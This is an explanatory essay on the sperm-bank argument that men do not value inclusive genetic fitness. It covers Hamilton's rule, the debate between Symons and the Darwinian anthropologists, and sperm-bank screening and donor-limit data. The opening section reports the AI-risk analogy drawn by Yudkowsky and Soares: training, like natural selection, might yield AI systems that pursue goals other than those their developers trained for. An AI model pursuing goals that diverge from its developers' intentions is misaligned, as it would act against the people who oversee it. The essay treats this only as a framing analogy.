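# The sperm-bank argument that humans do not value inclusive fitness

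## What the argument claims

Proponents of the sperm-bank argument claim that people do not, deep down, want to leave as many descendants as they can, even though natural selection shaped the human mind only by favoring genes that helped their bearers leave descendants. They point out that a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would line up to donate sperm, but sperm banks have to pay men to donate.

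The current version appears in *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book on the dangers of artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that plenty of people want children, so perhaps humans did turn out to want what selection favoured. They point out that people compete far harder for prestigious promotions and Ivy League places than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, and that the banks pay donors rather than charging them. Most tyrants in history never used their power to try to have thousands of children, and birth rates today are falling. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that many people prize having children, but say hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People chase sex, fame and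 power, which are at best rough proxies for reproductive success. The anthropologist Donald Symons made a version of the argument during a dispute of the 1980s and 1990s over how to apply Darwin to human behaviour.

Writers on AI risk took up the argument because of an analogy. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever scores well on some measure, much as natural selection favoured whatever spread genes. If selection could work by one standard for so long and still produce creatures that want other things, training might also produce systems that do not want what their developers trained them for. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022, posting as So8res) separated two claims, the first of which can be assessed without settling the second. The first, on which he hoped everyone could agree, is that humans regularly trade genetic fitness off against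 other things they value. The second, which he called stronger and more controversial, is that the future would go badly if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The quantity that men supposedly fail to value has a technical definition. An organism's fitness, in the simplest sense, is the number of offspring it can expect to have. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton widened the idea to cover relatives, who carry many of the same genes. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative can spread even if the help costs the bearer some offspring of its own, provided that

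rB > C.

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share a given gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives r as ½ between parent and child and between full siblings, ¼ between grandparent and grandchild, and ⅛ between full cousins. Suppose a woman forgoes one child and this lets her sister raise three more. Then rB is 1½, which is more than C, which is 1, so selection favours the disposition to help in this way. If she does the same for a cousin, rB is only ⅜ and selection works against it. Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024) repeats the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's quip that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at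 which rB equals C.

In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) distinguishes inclusive fitness, which is a property of an individual, from Hamilton's rule, which is a condition for a trait to spread through a population. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it produces by its own efforts plus its effects on the number of offspring others produce, each multiplied by relatedness (r). AI writers often call it "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF.

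This definition does not refer to what the organism wants. Biologists count costs and benefits in expected offspring, so a sterile worker ant that rears its mother's young may do very well by Hamilton's measure without having any aims. A man can likewise raise his inclusive fitness without caring about it. Asking whether men value inclusive fitness therefore means asking whether they care about this quantity or something close to it.

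A donor-conceived child carries half of the donor's genes, as does a child he raises. Donating mainly affects a man's own number of children, and in such cases one can neglect the kin terms in Hamilton's formula, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology*. To match one donor-conceived child by helping a brother or sister, he would have to bring about two nieces or nephews who would not otherwise have been born. To match it by raising another child himself, he would have to spend years and money on work that a donor leaves to somebody else.

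Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness excludes whatever part of an individual's reproduction is due to help from others and credits it to the helpers. In Birch's example, the larvae of a queen ant count towards the workers who rear them. People other than the donor raise a donor-conceived child, so a strict application of the definition might credit much of that child to them. The argument still works if it uses personal fitness, the number of offspring a man has, which Rubin presents as the alternative to inclusive fitness. A man with ten donor-conceived children has passed his genes to ten more people, regardless of who raised them.

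In Hamilton's sense, the cost C of donating sperm is only the number of other children the donor loses by doing so. For most men that would be close to zero, though it might not be if the donor's wife found out and left. Time, embarrassment and inconvenience count only if they reduce the number of his descendants. Actual men care a good deal about these things, and much of the argument depends on this difference between the two ways of counting cost.

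### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares give the observations and the conclusion and leave the reader to connect them. Laid out in full, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If a man valued his genetic fitness, knew that donation would raise it, was able to donate, and found donation cheap, he would try to donate.
2. Many men know about donation, are able to donate, and would find it cheap.
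3. Few of these men try.
4. So few of these men value their genetic fitness.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its first three steps has to accept the fourth. Any flaw is in the first two steps, which together contain four assumptions.

One condition is that the man knows donating would give him more descendants. He may know that sperm banks exist without having thought of them that way, or he may have no idea how many children a donor typically fathers. Another condition is access. Banks choose their donors, so a man who expects to fail the screening or lives far from any clinic has no opportunity to turn down. A third is that donating doesn't seem too burdensome to him, given the appointments, the medical questions, and the thought of an unknown child turning up in twenty years. Finally, step 1 as stated is too strong unless the man has no stronger aim that conflicts with donating,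 since he might value his fitness and still put his marriage first.

Simple arithmetic shows how these assumptions interact. Let w be the value a man places on one additional genetic child whom he will never raise, n the number of such children he expects to get by applying to a bank, and c the burden of applying and donating, measured in whatever he cares about. He will apply if wn > c. If he doesn't apply, we can infer only that w is at most c/n, a limit that gets closer to zero as donation gets easier and the expected number of children grows. A man who expects the bank to reject him, or who thinks a donor fathers one child when the true figure is ten, has a small n and so a weak reason to apply even if w is large. Inconvenience and competing aims raise c. Suppose donating would be as much bother to a man as giving up ten free weekends, and he expects ten children from it. If he declines,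 he values each child at no more than one weekend, which would be surprising if he cared about spreading his genes.

The arithmetic also depends on w staying the same from child to child. Fitness as biologists define it has no natural stopping point, and a tenth child adds as much as a first. But a man might sincerely want his genes to carry on and think two children are enough. He would have no reason to donate, and his indifference to sperm banks would show that he does not want unlimited fitness, but he could still care about his genes. A childless man who neither donates nor wants to is better evidence of indifference to one's genes than a father of two.

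The evidence so far is that most men don't donate. That banks pay donors is separate and arguably better evidence. A bank needs few donors, since one man can supply many families. If even a small fraction of men were keen enough to donate for nothing, they could supply all the sperm the banks need, and the payment would fall to zero or men would start to offer money for a place. Banks that still pay have presumably not found enough such men among those they would accept. Keen men may exist but fail the screening, and a bank may be paying donors to keep their appointments month after month rather than to be willing to donate at all. Still, the payment is evidence about the keenest men and not only about the average man, so it is harder to explain away by saying that most people have never thought about the matter.

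People plan for years and compete hard for promotions and university places, so laziness does not explain the empty waiting rooms at sperm banks. The tyrants had as much opportunity as anyone to have many children, but they lived before anyone knew about genes, so their behavior is evidence only about the desire for children. Egg donation is a weaker case than sperm donation because it involves hormone treatment and a minor operation, and a woman who declines may be objecting only to those. The argument is therefore strongest when confined to men.

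### Three conclusions of different strength

"Men do not value genetic fitness" can mean several things, and people who argue over the sperm-bank point are often arguing about different ones.

The weak conclusion is that men do not *maximise* their genetic fitness. It needs only two of the four assumptions above: that a man knew of donation and that he could have done it. The assumptions about how unpleasant donation feels and about rival aims are unnecessary, because someone who truly maximised fitness would have no competing aims, and embarrassment would matter to him only if it left him with fewer descendants. Soares thought this conclusion should be beyond dispute, but *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to his post, called it untrue. It defines a maximiser as an agent that makes its best attempt at the best option. An agent that works through rough proxies, or fails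 to carry out a plan it recognises as best, still counts, though as a mediocre maximiser. On that definition, a man who wants children and does his clumsy best to have them might qualify. The disagreement is mostly about the word "maximise". If it means taking the available steps that would most increase one's fitness, the men who ignore sperm banks are not doing it.

The middle conclusion is that men give genetic fitness little weight beside their other aims. Sperm donation is most useful as evidence for this conclusion, because the conclusion is about w and c/n is a bound on w. How tight the bound is depends on facts about clinics and about men: what donation demands, how many applicants banks accept, how many children result, what men know and what they say puts them off. If donation turned out to be burdensome and most applicants failed, the bound would be loose and the middle conclusion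 would lose much of its support.

The strong conclusion, which Yudkowsky and Soares draw, is that men do not value genetic fitness for its own sake at all. It seems to them that "most humans simply don't care about genetic fitness at all, in the deep sense". On their account, people care about friendship, love, family and children, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes as such. They allow that "a handful" of people may care deeply about propagating their genes, but they are somewhat sceptical even of these, since a man who boasts of his many offspring may really be enjoying the sense of beating the competition.

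Evidence from sperm banks alone cannot show that w is exactly zero. As long as donating has some downside for a man, his refusal is compatible with a small positive w, so the upper bound on w stays above zero however many men refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares base the strong conclusion on a thought experiment in which parents happily let a treatment replace their children's DNA with something better, and they use the donation evidence mainly to prepare the reader for it.

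The strong conclusion also appears outside the discussion of AI. An essay in Discover magazine, written when evolutionary psychology was still new, put it more bluntly than Yudkowsky and Soares do. The essayist wrote that nobody really strives to spread his or her genes, apart from a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen, the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel laureates, and "other weirdos". He or she based this claim on an account of what natural selection can and cannot build into a mind.

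## Evolutionary theory: why selection need not produce a wish to spread genes

The claim that nobody strives to spread his or her genes arose in an argument among people who all accepted Darwin. In the 1970s a group of anthropologists began applying new work on natural selection, including Hamilton's, to the societies they studied. Two of them, Napoleon Chagnon and William Irons, organised symposia for the American Anthropological Association's 1976 meeting, and a book followed in 1979. In *Two Decades of a New Paradigm*, Irons and Cronk list the contributors' questions, such as whether people help kin more than non-kin and whether striving for status is a means to having more children. Symons called the school Darwinian anthropology.

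Irons wrote in 1979 that evolved tendencies cause human behaviour to take the form that maximises inclusive fitness. In 1985 Paul Turke and Laura Betzig turned this into a formal prediction that people will behave in ways that maximise their reproductive success through their descendants and other relatives. Neither statement was about sperm banks, but if they held without qualification for modern men, many men would try to donate.

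Writers sympathetic to the approach differed over how to qualify it. Austin Hughes held that any biological explanation of a widespread current behaviour must refer to what the behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), an anthropologist and a psychologist who sided with Symons, quoted Hughes as an example of the view they opposed. Irons and Cronk describe the expectation more cautiously, saying that people should behave in ways that would raise their inclusive fitness in environments like those of the human past. Men's indifference to sperm banks is a problem for the hypothesis on Hughes's principle, but the cautious version implies nothing about sperm banks, because nothing in the human past resembled one.

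The school had some successes. Chagnon and a colleague studied film of an axe fight in a Yanomamo village where almost all the villagers were related to one another. They found that people who fought on the same side were more closely related to one another than villagers were on average, and less closely related to their opponents. In 1980 Susan Essock-Vitale and Michael McGuire derived five predictions from Hamilton's theory and the theory of reciprocal help, and checked them against fifteen studies of various societies. Of the thirty tests the data allowed, 27 came out as predicted, one went the other way and two were unclear. But these studies are evidence about whom people help, not about what the helpers want, since a man who is simply fond of his brothers will also take their side in a fight.

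The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected that many societies have no words for fractions, so their members could not calculate how closely they are related to anyone. The Darwinian anthropologists Irons and Cronk repeat the biologist Richard Dawkins's answer, that a snail grows its shell in a logarithmic spiral without knowing what a logarithm is. This is a good answer, but it also removes a reason to expect people to care about their genes. If people can behave as Hamilton's rule requires without knowing the rule, they can also do so without wanting inclusive fitness.

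Both sides agreed that people do not consciously aim at fitness. They disagreed about whether people have a general, unconscious striving to reproduce, and whether counting people's children could reveal it.

### A chess program that knows only "win"

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, began from the definition of an adaptation as a feature that exists because it helped its bearers to reproduce in past environments. Calling something an adaptation therefore implies nothing about who has the most children today. Fever may be an adaptation for fighting infection, yet people with the highest fevers may have fewer children than people with none, because people with none were never ill. A taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it now benefits the people who have it.

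Symons mainly criticized the psychologist Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the variety of human societies comes from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Symons argued that no such rule could exist. Borrowing an analogy from Turke, his opponent, he said that a mind built on Dunbar's rule would be like a chess program consisting only of the instruction "win".

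Such a program could not choose a move without some way of working out where each move leads and judging whether the resulting position is good. Similarly, a person whose only rule was to leave many descendants would not know whether to eat a berry, trust a stranger, or cross a river before dark. He would not learn how these choices affected his number of grandchildren for fifty years, too late to use the information.

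Tooby and Cosmides developed this into a general argument against all-purpose minds. The philosopher Sterelny summarises their reasons in *The Adapted Mind*, his 1995 review of the book in which the argument appeared. An all-purpose learner faces a combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply faster than it can consider them. Some lessons, such as who one's enemies are, are too dangerous to learn by trial and error. And some regularities held for thousands of generations but cannot be seen within one lifetime. Natural selection can exploit these regularities because its trials are spread over many lives. People whose tastes and fears happened to fit a regularity left more descendants, and their children inherited those tastes and fears. On this view, people have an appetite for sweet things, a fear of snakes, sexual attraction and love of their children, but no separate system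 that directs these towards reproduction.

The chess analogy proves less than Symons wanted. A chess program cannot consist only of "win", but a working program does contain a definition of winning, and everything else in the program is there to bring a win about. Symons's argument rules out a mind that has nothing except a wish for descendants, but a mind could still have all the specific desires and also a wish for descendants that it consults when making long-term plans. Humans do make long-term plans, and Symons himself wrote in *The Evolution of Human Sexuality* (1979) that mind is usually about "the rare, the difficult, and the future", since habit takes care of the rest.

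There are reasons to doubt that selection added a wish to spread genes. Sterelny points out that a mechanism for helping relatives can evolve only if some detectable feature has gone along with relatedness over many generations, since the mechanism needs something to respond to. Our ancestors could not perceive genes, but a man could perceive a woman, a pregnancy and a baby in the camp. If he desired the woman and grew fond of the baby, he would already have been doing most of what a wish for descendants would have led him to do. He could not father children without sex, so an additional wish for children he would never meet would rarely have changed his behaviour, and selection can act on a wish only through its effects on behaviour. Selection also does not supply every useful trait. For example, as Sterelny remarks, men might benefit from being able to detect ovulation, but they have no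 such ability.

None of this is conclusive. An ancestral man who wanted many descendants might have taken more wives, or arranged more marriages for his sons, than a man who did not. Whether people have this desire is a question for observation, preferably of a situation in which having descendants and satisfying ordinary desires require different actions.

### Sperm banks as a natural experiment

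Symons thought the modern world was full of such situations. He treated new environments as natural experiments on human nature, while his opponents were puzzled by behaviour that reduced fitness in them. His example was the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in Central Africa, whom tobacco and cannabis had reached only recently. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day to get a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to acquire food and goods, and Efe men with more goods had more success in obtaining wives.

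A researcher who expects behaviour to maximise fitness has to look for some hidden reproductive benefit of smoking. Symons saw no reason to expect one. Tobacco and cannabis act directly on brain mechanisms that evolved when neither was available, so studying their effects can help us understand those mechanisms. We may likewise learn more about human appetite from fast food than from hunter-gatherer diets, because fast-food makers can supply sugar, salt and fat in amounts our ancestors never encountered.

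The psychologist Steven Pinker applies the same reasoning to sex in *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (Quillette, 2025), a memoir of Symons, who died in 2024. Selection cannot intervene in behaviour as it happens. It can only favour genes for brains whose desires led, over the long run and in past environments, to more surviving offspring. Contraception, artificial insemination and other inventions have since broken the link between sex and offspring. Pinker writes that men therefore respond to whatever superficially resembles the opportunities by which their ancestors had children, as Darwinians should expect. It follows, he says, that contraception does not put people off sex and that sperm banks are not plagued by "reverse embezzlement".

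Men do not find sex less attractive when contraception prevents offspring, yet sperm banks, which offer offspring without sex, have to pay donors. Both facts would be surprising if men wanted sex mainly as a way to get descendants. Either one alone would be weaker evidence, since a man who eventually wants a large family may still use contraception this year, and a man may avoid sperm banks because he dislikes clinics.

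The joke about "reverse embezzlement" is also a prediction. If a man who worked at a sperm bank wanted above all to spread his genes, he would secretly add his own sperm to the stock, whereas an ordinary embezzler secretly takes money out of a bank. He would label his samples with the numbers of popular donors and father hundreds of children he had never met.

In one way this is a better test than asking why more men don't apply to be donors, because lack of access and ignorance can't explain an employee's restraint. He already works in the building and knows how many families each donor supplies, and nobody screens him. In the terms used earlier, his n is large, and his c is mostly his conscience and the risk to his job.

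Conscience and fear of losing his job could stop a technician with a moderate wish for descendants from substituting his own sperm for a donor's. But the same restraints apply to people who handle money, and embezzlement is still a familiar crime because enough employees want money badly enough. If the desire for more descendants were nearly as common and as strong as the desire for more money, sperm banks would need auditors to catch these substitutions too. A few fertility doctors have inseminated patients with their own sperm, so the opportunity existed, but it is hard to say how many others did it without being discovered. Laboratories check their cash more often than they check the paternity of their customers' children, so the lack of more known cases is weaker evidence than a lack of missing money would be. It still counts against a general desire strong enough to make the practice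 routine.

In 1990, Symons used family size, rather than sperm banks, to make the point. He observed that people in industrial societies typically have far fewer children than they could, and that most choose this knowingly. They know they could have many more because they know couples of ordinary means who do, but few decide to copy those couples.

The fact that many people choose small families fills a gap in the sperm-bank argument. A man may never have thought about how donating would affect his number of descendants, but everyone knows that having another child adds one. This evidence is weaker in another way, because raising another child takes a great deal of money and sleep, so parents who stop at two may want descendants quite strongly but want other things more. Selection may also favour small families, since parents who concentrate their resources on two children may end up with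 more grandchildren than parents who spread them over six. That explanation does not apply to sperm donation, because the donor spends nothing on the resulting children and has no less to give the children he raises. Someone who argues that humans do value inclusive fitness therefore needs a different explanation for each kind of evidence.

### What Alexander and Turke replied

Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, gave the most developed account on the other side. In *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics*, he argued that pleasure, satisfaction and the avoidance of pain are proximate functions, which exist only because they served the ultimate function of reproducing genes. But human pleasures line up with reproductive returns, he added, only if one interprets them "in terms of the environments of history". In the present environment, which he called novel and rapidly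 changing, people might instead pursue surrogates of reproductive success. He listed this novelty and rapid change among the main obstacles to understanding culture in evolutionary terms.

Alexander also held that the goal of reproduction is unconscious. If the hypothesis is correct, he wrote, people have evolved to reject this goal whenever they are asked to evaluate it consciously. He connected this with self-deception, which he thought useful to creatures who are very good at catching one another in deliberate lies. He therefore thought the right test was whether people behave as the theory predicts before they learn what it predicts, whether or not they think they do.

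Someone who holds this view expects men to say they have no interest in spreading their genes, so a survey in which they say so would not trouble him. The sperm-bank argument is harder for him to dismiss because it is about what men do. Men who deny wanting descendants but unconsciously want them should still tend to donate, giving some other reason, such as a wish to help childless couples. Most men don't donate. Alexander can reply that clinics are not part of the environments of history, in which case the lack of donors is not evidence against him either. If he appeals to both unconscious wishes and the novelty of clinics, no behaviour at a sperm bank could count against his hypothesis. It remains testable in societies that live more as our ancestors did, but those tests concern patterns of behaviour.

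Alexander's essay does mention sperm banks, but as an example of people paying to have children. He listed wants that profit-seeking companies cater to, and included people's wish to pay heavily for the chance of having children in the distant future. He evidently had in mind customers who pay to store their own sperm. Such customers exist, but a man who pays to freeze his sperm before cancer treatment usually hopes to raise the resulting child with a partner. His payment shows that he wants to be a genetic father, but it is poor evidence that he would like fifty more children raised by other families.

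According to Symons, Turke replied that Darwinian anthropologists had been studying the mind all along. He said the mechanism that interested them was consciousness, by which he meant the ability to imagine scenarios and coordinate information from more specialised mechanisms. Turke thought this ability had evolved to deal with the new social conditions that people have kept creating since culture began. He described behaviour that failed to serve reproduction in a novel environment as potentially "off track".

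Symons answered that fitness maximising is not part of the human design, so a person who leaves few descendants has not departed from that design in the way that a person with six fingers on each hand has. He also thought Turke's hypothesis close to a tautology. Turke inferred from surprisingly adaptive behaviour that the mind must contain machinery that approximates a fitness maximiser. But any adaptive behaviour must come from machinery that produces adaptive behaviour, and we learn nothing from this about how the machinery works.

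Symons is right that counting children cannot by itself identify a mechanism, but he did not show his stronger claim that fitness maximising is found nowhere in human minds. Sterelny accepted most of the negative case against Darwinian anthropology but doubted much of what Symons's allies put in its place. He thought it hard to establish that the mind has a specialised mechanism for any given task, and he doubted that there is a single human design. If he is right, a few people might care about descendants in a way that most do not. The sperm-bank argument is compatible with this, because it requires only that most men lack a strong general desire for descendants. It does not depend on how many specialised mechanisms the mind contains.

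### Are sperm banks simply too new?

Sterelny gives the standard example of evolutionary mismatch, in which an adaptation stops having its old effect because the environment has changed. A hedgehog in danger rolls into a ball, which works against foxes but not against cars. Nobody concludes from hedgehog deaths on the road that hedgehogs have no interest in staying alive. By the same reasoning, the shortage of men at sperm banks doesn't show that men have no interest in reproducing.

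Mismatch is a very plausible explanation of why men don't donate. Sperm banks are only a few generations old, and a sterile cup in a clinic has none of the features that led men to father children in the past, so it doesn't arouse the same desires. Symons would have agreed that anyone who cites sperm banks to refute Darwin has misunderstood what natural selection can do.

Anyone who accepts this explanation still accepts the weak conclusion, that men fail to take an available and easy step that would greatly increase their number of descendants. They probably have to accept more than that, because newness does not normally stop people from using a good means to something they want. Telephones were as new to human evolution as sperm banks are, yet people who wanted to talk to distant relatives started using them at once. Selection did not first have to give them a liking for telephones, because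 they knew what they wanted and could see that a telephone would get it for them. A man who wanted descendants in the same way could learn from a sperm bank's leaflet that donating would help him have them.

A hedgehog rolls up in response to a looming shape, and it has no separate idea of survival against which to judge that policy. A defender who says that sperm banks are too recent is therefore treating men's reproductive desires as more like the hedgehog's reflex than like the wish to telephone one's sister. On this account, reproduction is at most an implicit goal, an outcome that men's desires tended to produce in the past rather than one that men represent and plan for. That may be all Alexander wanted to claim. It is also most of what Symons claimed, and it considerably supports the middle conclusion.

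A man might explicitly want descendants and still have no interest in donating to a sperm bank. He might say that a child he never sees does not feel like his, as many men probably would. But if he loses interest when the child is out of sight, then he wants the child's company or the experience of being a father, and genetic descent matters to him only as part of that. Another man might be satisfied with two children. His explicit goal would still involve descent, so the mismatch reply does not also establish the strong conclusion.

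Turke is least able to use this reply. If consciousness evolved to help people handle novel social conditions, as he proposed, it should be good at recognizing the value of a new institution that lets men have descendants for an afternoon's effort. Symons also thought the mind was for dealing with rare and future events, but on his account it pursues ordinary emotional rewards. Men imagine sex with film stars in some detail without ever expecting it to happen, while very few seem to daydream about anonymous paternity, which is much easier to arrange.

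### What selection would do with more time

If sperm banks lasted for thousands of years, selection might eventually change how men feel about them. This would require that men differ in their readiness to donate, that some of the difference is genetic, and that readier men leave more descendants because they donate. The second condition is the doubtful one. Symons notes that consistent selection on a trait usually leaves little heritable variation in it. Readiness to donate is more likely than most traits to have kept some, because until recently it made no difference to anyone's fitness, so selection would not have removed the variation. But there is no direct evidence here that this readiness is heritable.

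A rough calculation gives a sense of the speed. Suppose a rare gene variant makes one in a hundred of the men who carry it become donors, and each donor has ten extra children as a result. If men have two children on average, male carriers average 2.1. Female carriers gain nothing, so over both sexes carriers have about 2.5 per cent more children than other people. The odds of finding the variant at a random place in the gene pool then grow by a factor of about 1.025 in each generation. To rise from one copy in 10,000 to one copy in two, the odds must grow roughly 10,000-fold, which takes

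ln(10,000) / ln(1.025) ≈ 373 generations,

or about 11,000 years at thirty years to a generation. If many existing variants each made a small difference, selection could move the average man's readiness faster than this, since it would not have to wait for one rare variant to spread.

Limited demand would also slow the spread of an inherited willingness to donate. Banks need few donors, and willingness is an advantage only while there are recipients to supply. By the time half of the copies of the gene in the population were the donating variant, donors would be fathering about one child in twenty-five. Unless demand had grown to match, carriers would be competing with each other for the same donor places, and the advantage would shrink. Meanwhile, any inherited tendency to want children in the ordinary way could spread faster, because most children are born to couples and, where contraception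 is cheap, couples who want more children can have them.

Even if selection did make men eager to donate sperm, it would not necessarily give them a wish to spread their genes. It would favour any trait that led them to donate, such as a liking for the fee, sympathy for childless couples, tolerance for paperwork, or enjoyment of the procedure. After ten thousand years of such selection, a man might be keen to donate without wanting to spread his genes.

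## Clinic records: what sperm donation costs and yields

How much a man's refusal to donate shows depends on c, the burden of applying and donating, and n, the number of children he can expect from it. Sperm banks reject most applicants and require a lot of the rest, so a sceptic can reply that c is large, n is small and men's refusal proves little. Banks and clinics have published enough figures to check this.

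### What a donor has to do

The fullest description of the process comes from Cryos International, a Danish company and one of the world's largest sperm banks. In *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men applying to be sperm donors*, Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023) followed every man who applied to Cryos in Denmark and the United States during 2018 and 2019. Pacey, Pennings and their colleagues all work for Cryos or sit on its scientific advisory committee.

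A man first filled in a form on Cryos's website. If he met the basic criteria, Cryos invited him to give a semen sample, which its staff froze and thawed. They wanted at least five million moving sperm per millilitre after thawing, because many samples that look normal when fresh do not survive freezing. He then received a long questionnaire about his habits, his health and his relatives' illnesses. Cryos rejected men who had ever paid for sex or injected recreational drugs, and it rejected others because of psoriasis or a family history of Huntington's disease. The remaining men had a medical consultation, an interview with a nurse about their psychological suitability, and blood and urine tests for infections and 46 inherited disorders.

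After that a man could start donating, which took up most of the time. According to descriptions collected in *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an online essay that encourages able men to donate, a typical contract at an American bank required one or two samples a week for at least six months, and often for a year. Donors had to abstain from sex for two or three days before each visit, so a man who went twice a week had about one free day in seven. The sociologist Rene Almeling, quoted in the essay, said that donors "basically have to schedule their sex lives for a year". Cryos donors also had to return for blood and urine tests, every 90 days if their samples were going to the European Union and every 180 days if they were going to the United States.

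Cryos paid about €65 to €70 for each ejaculate, and only after the sample had passed every test. Men who failed or withdrew got nothing. A man who donated once a week for a year would make roughly €3,500. If each visit took two hours, he would earn more than €30 an hour, not counting the time spent on unpaid screening.

Donation can still burden donors after their contracts end. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), in its July 2026 position paper on international limits for donors, notes that many countries now allow only identity-release donation, in which the adult child can learn who the donor was. Home DNA tests often identify anonymous donors too. One American donor quoted in *The Morality of Sperm Donation* wrote that more than one woman had refused to date him because he had donated. Such refusals are a cost even in Hamilton's sense if they mean he has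 fewer children with a partner, though he would have to lose a great many to offset his reproductive gain from donating.

Cryos took men aged 18 to 45, and according to *Recent decline in sperm motility among donor candidates at a sperm bank*, its Danish candidates lived in or near the four cities where it had premises. The c is much higher for a man who lives three hours from the nearest bank than for a student who lives down the road.

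### Rejected, or gone

Cryos accepted 444 of the 11,712 applicants, or 3.8 per cent. Pacey and colleagues give the reasons for losing the others:

| Outcome | Denmark | United States | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew or stopped responding | 2,861 | 3,570 | 6,431 |
| Rejected on the first form | 768 | 604 | 1,372 |
| Rejected for semen quality | 940 | 372 | 1,312 |
| Rejected for health, genetic or infection reasons | 813 | 1,226 | 2,039 |
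| Put on a waiting list | 112 | 2 | 114 |
| Accepted, with samples released for use | 384 | 60 | 444 |
| All applicants | 5,878 | 5,834 | 11,712 |

An acceptance rate of about 4 per cent is fairly typical of European banks. A clinic in the north-east of England had accepted 3.6 per cent of 1,101 candidates some years earlier, and the European Sperm Bank, a competitor of Cryos, told CNE.news that it approved 3 to 5 per cent (*EU states push for cap on cross border sperm donation*). Some banks elsewhere have reported much higher rates. One in Henan, China, accepted 23 per cent, though it seems to have counted only men who had already met the basic requirements.

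The 4 per cent figure combines two different groups. Cryos rejected 4,723 men because of their sperm or family history, whatever their motives. Another 6,431 men left of their own accord, which is evidence of what they wanted, since a man set on having descendants would not fill in a form and then ignore the bank's reply.

In Denmark, almost 95 per cent of the men who dropped out did so before giving a first sample. Pacey and colleagues suggest that many were never serious or feared rejection. In the United States, more than half of those who dropped out had already passed the semen test and received the medical questionnaire. Pacey and colleagues think these men may have been unwilling to disclose so much, perhaps because of their health insurance, or may only have wanted a free semen analysis.

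Dropping out at the questionnaire is ambiguous evidence about motive. Cryos rejected about two-thirds of the men who returned it, so some of those who didn't may have read the questions and correctly concluded that they would fail. Later withdrawals are clearer evidence. Cryos approved 604 men to start donating, but 120 of them, a fifth, withdrew or stopped responding before it had released any of their samples, even though they had passed nearly every test and would be paid. A few may have moved away or fallen ill, and some probably had partners who objected. Still, it is hard to imagine a fifth of the applicants accepted by a medical school dropping out at the same stage.

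The 4 per cent figure also underestimates a determined man's chance of passing, because some applicants withdrew. Among the men about whom it reached a decision at each stage, Cryos passed 81 per cent on the first form, 78 per cent on semen quality, 32 per cent on the questionnaire, 90 per cent at the consultation, 82 per cent on the genetic and infection tests, and 92 per cent on the final release tests. Multiplying these rates gives about 14 per cent. This assumes that the men who withdrew would have done as well as those who stayed, which is probably too generous, since many may have screened themselves out. If all of them would have failed, the figure is 4 per cent, so a persistent applicant's chance lies between the two.

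The same records show that Cryos received about 2,900 Danish applications a year in 2018 and 2019. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* (Thirup, Skytte and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar number, 3,031, for the year to April 2024. Denmark has roughly a million men aged 18 to 45, so about three in a thousand apply in a given year. If that rate held for the 27 years a man is eligible and nobody applied twice, around 8 per cent of Danish men would apply to Cryos at some time in their lives, and other Danish banks would add to this. Applying is therefore less rare than the sperm-bank argument suggests, at least in a country with a famous sperm bank that pays donors. Most men never apply, however, and half of those who do lose interest almost at once.

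### Children per donor

Ole Schou, then the director of Cryos, told a journalist that its average donor would have 25 children and that some would have more than 100. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* repeats the remark, which is several years old and comes from someone with a commercial interest in selling sperm. Official British figures are lower. Diena.lt's *Šokiruojantys skaičiai*, a 2026 Lithuanian news report, gives data from the UK's fertility regulator on 1,569 donors with at least 12 children each. Together they had at least 23,036 children, or about 15 each, and four men had 41 or more. The regulator selected the most heavily used donors, so the average for all British donors must be lower than 15.

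The British figures are low partly because the United Kingdom limits each donor to ten families. ESHRE lists national limits ranging from one child per donor in Cyprus and Malta to 12 families in Denmark and the Netherlands. Belgium, Norway and Sweden allow six families, and France allows ten children. Germany only recommends a limit, of 15 families. The United States has no legally enforced national limit, according to the Donor Conception Network, a British charity for families with donor-conceived children.

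These limits constrain a donor less than they appear to, because each one generally applies within one country and banks export sperm. ESHRE reports that some banks set their own worldwide limit, as high as 75 families, and others set none. CNews' *Plus de 200 enfants* (2025) describes a Danish donor whose sperm went to 67 clinics in 14 countries and produced at least 197 children. He turned out to carry a gene that raises the risk of cancer. National limits are also broken within the countries that set them. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* (2026) reports that Belgium's medicines agency had found 121 breaches of the country's rule by September 2026, including two clinics' overuse of a different donor, from Cryos, who had 53 children in 39 Belgian families.

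Cases like these have led to a campaign for a European limit. In June 2025 Sweden and Belgium, supported by France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Spain, raised the matter at a meeting of EU health ministers (Euronews, 2025). The ethics councils of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had already called for an international limit. In July 2026 ESHRE proposed a limit of 50 families per donor across the EU, to fall in stages to 15 or fewer. It also wants banks to stop supplying a donor's sperm to new families 20 years after his first donation. None of this is law yet. *Sædbank-skandalen* (Hole, 2026) reports that Norwegian officials are also working for an international limit. It adds that Norway's health directorate did not know whether clinics there had used any of the 81 donors involved in a Danish scandal.

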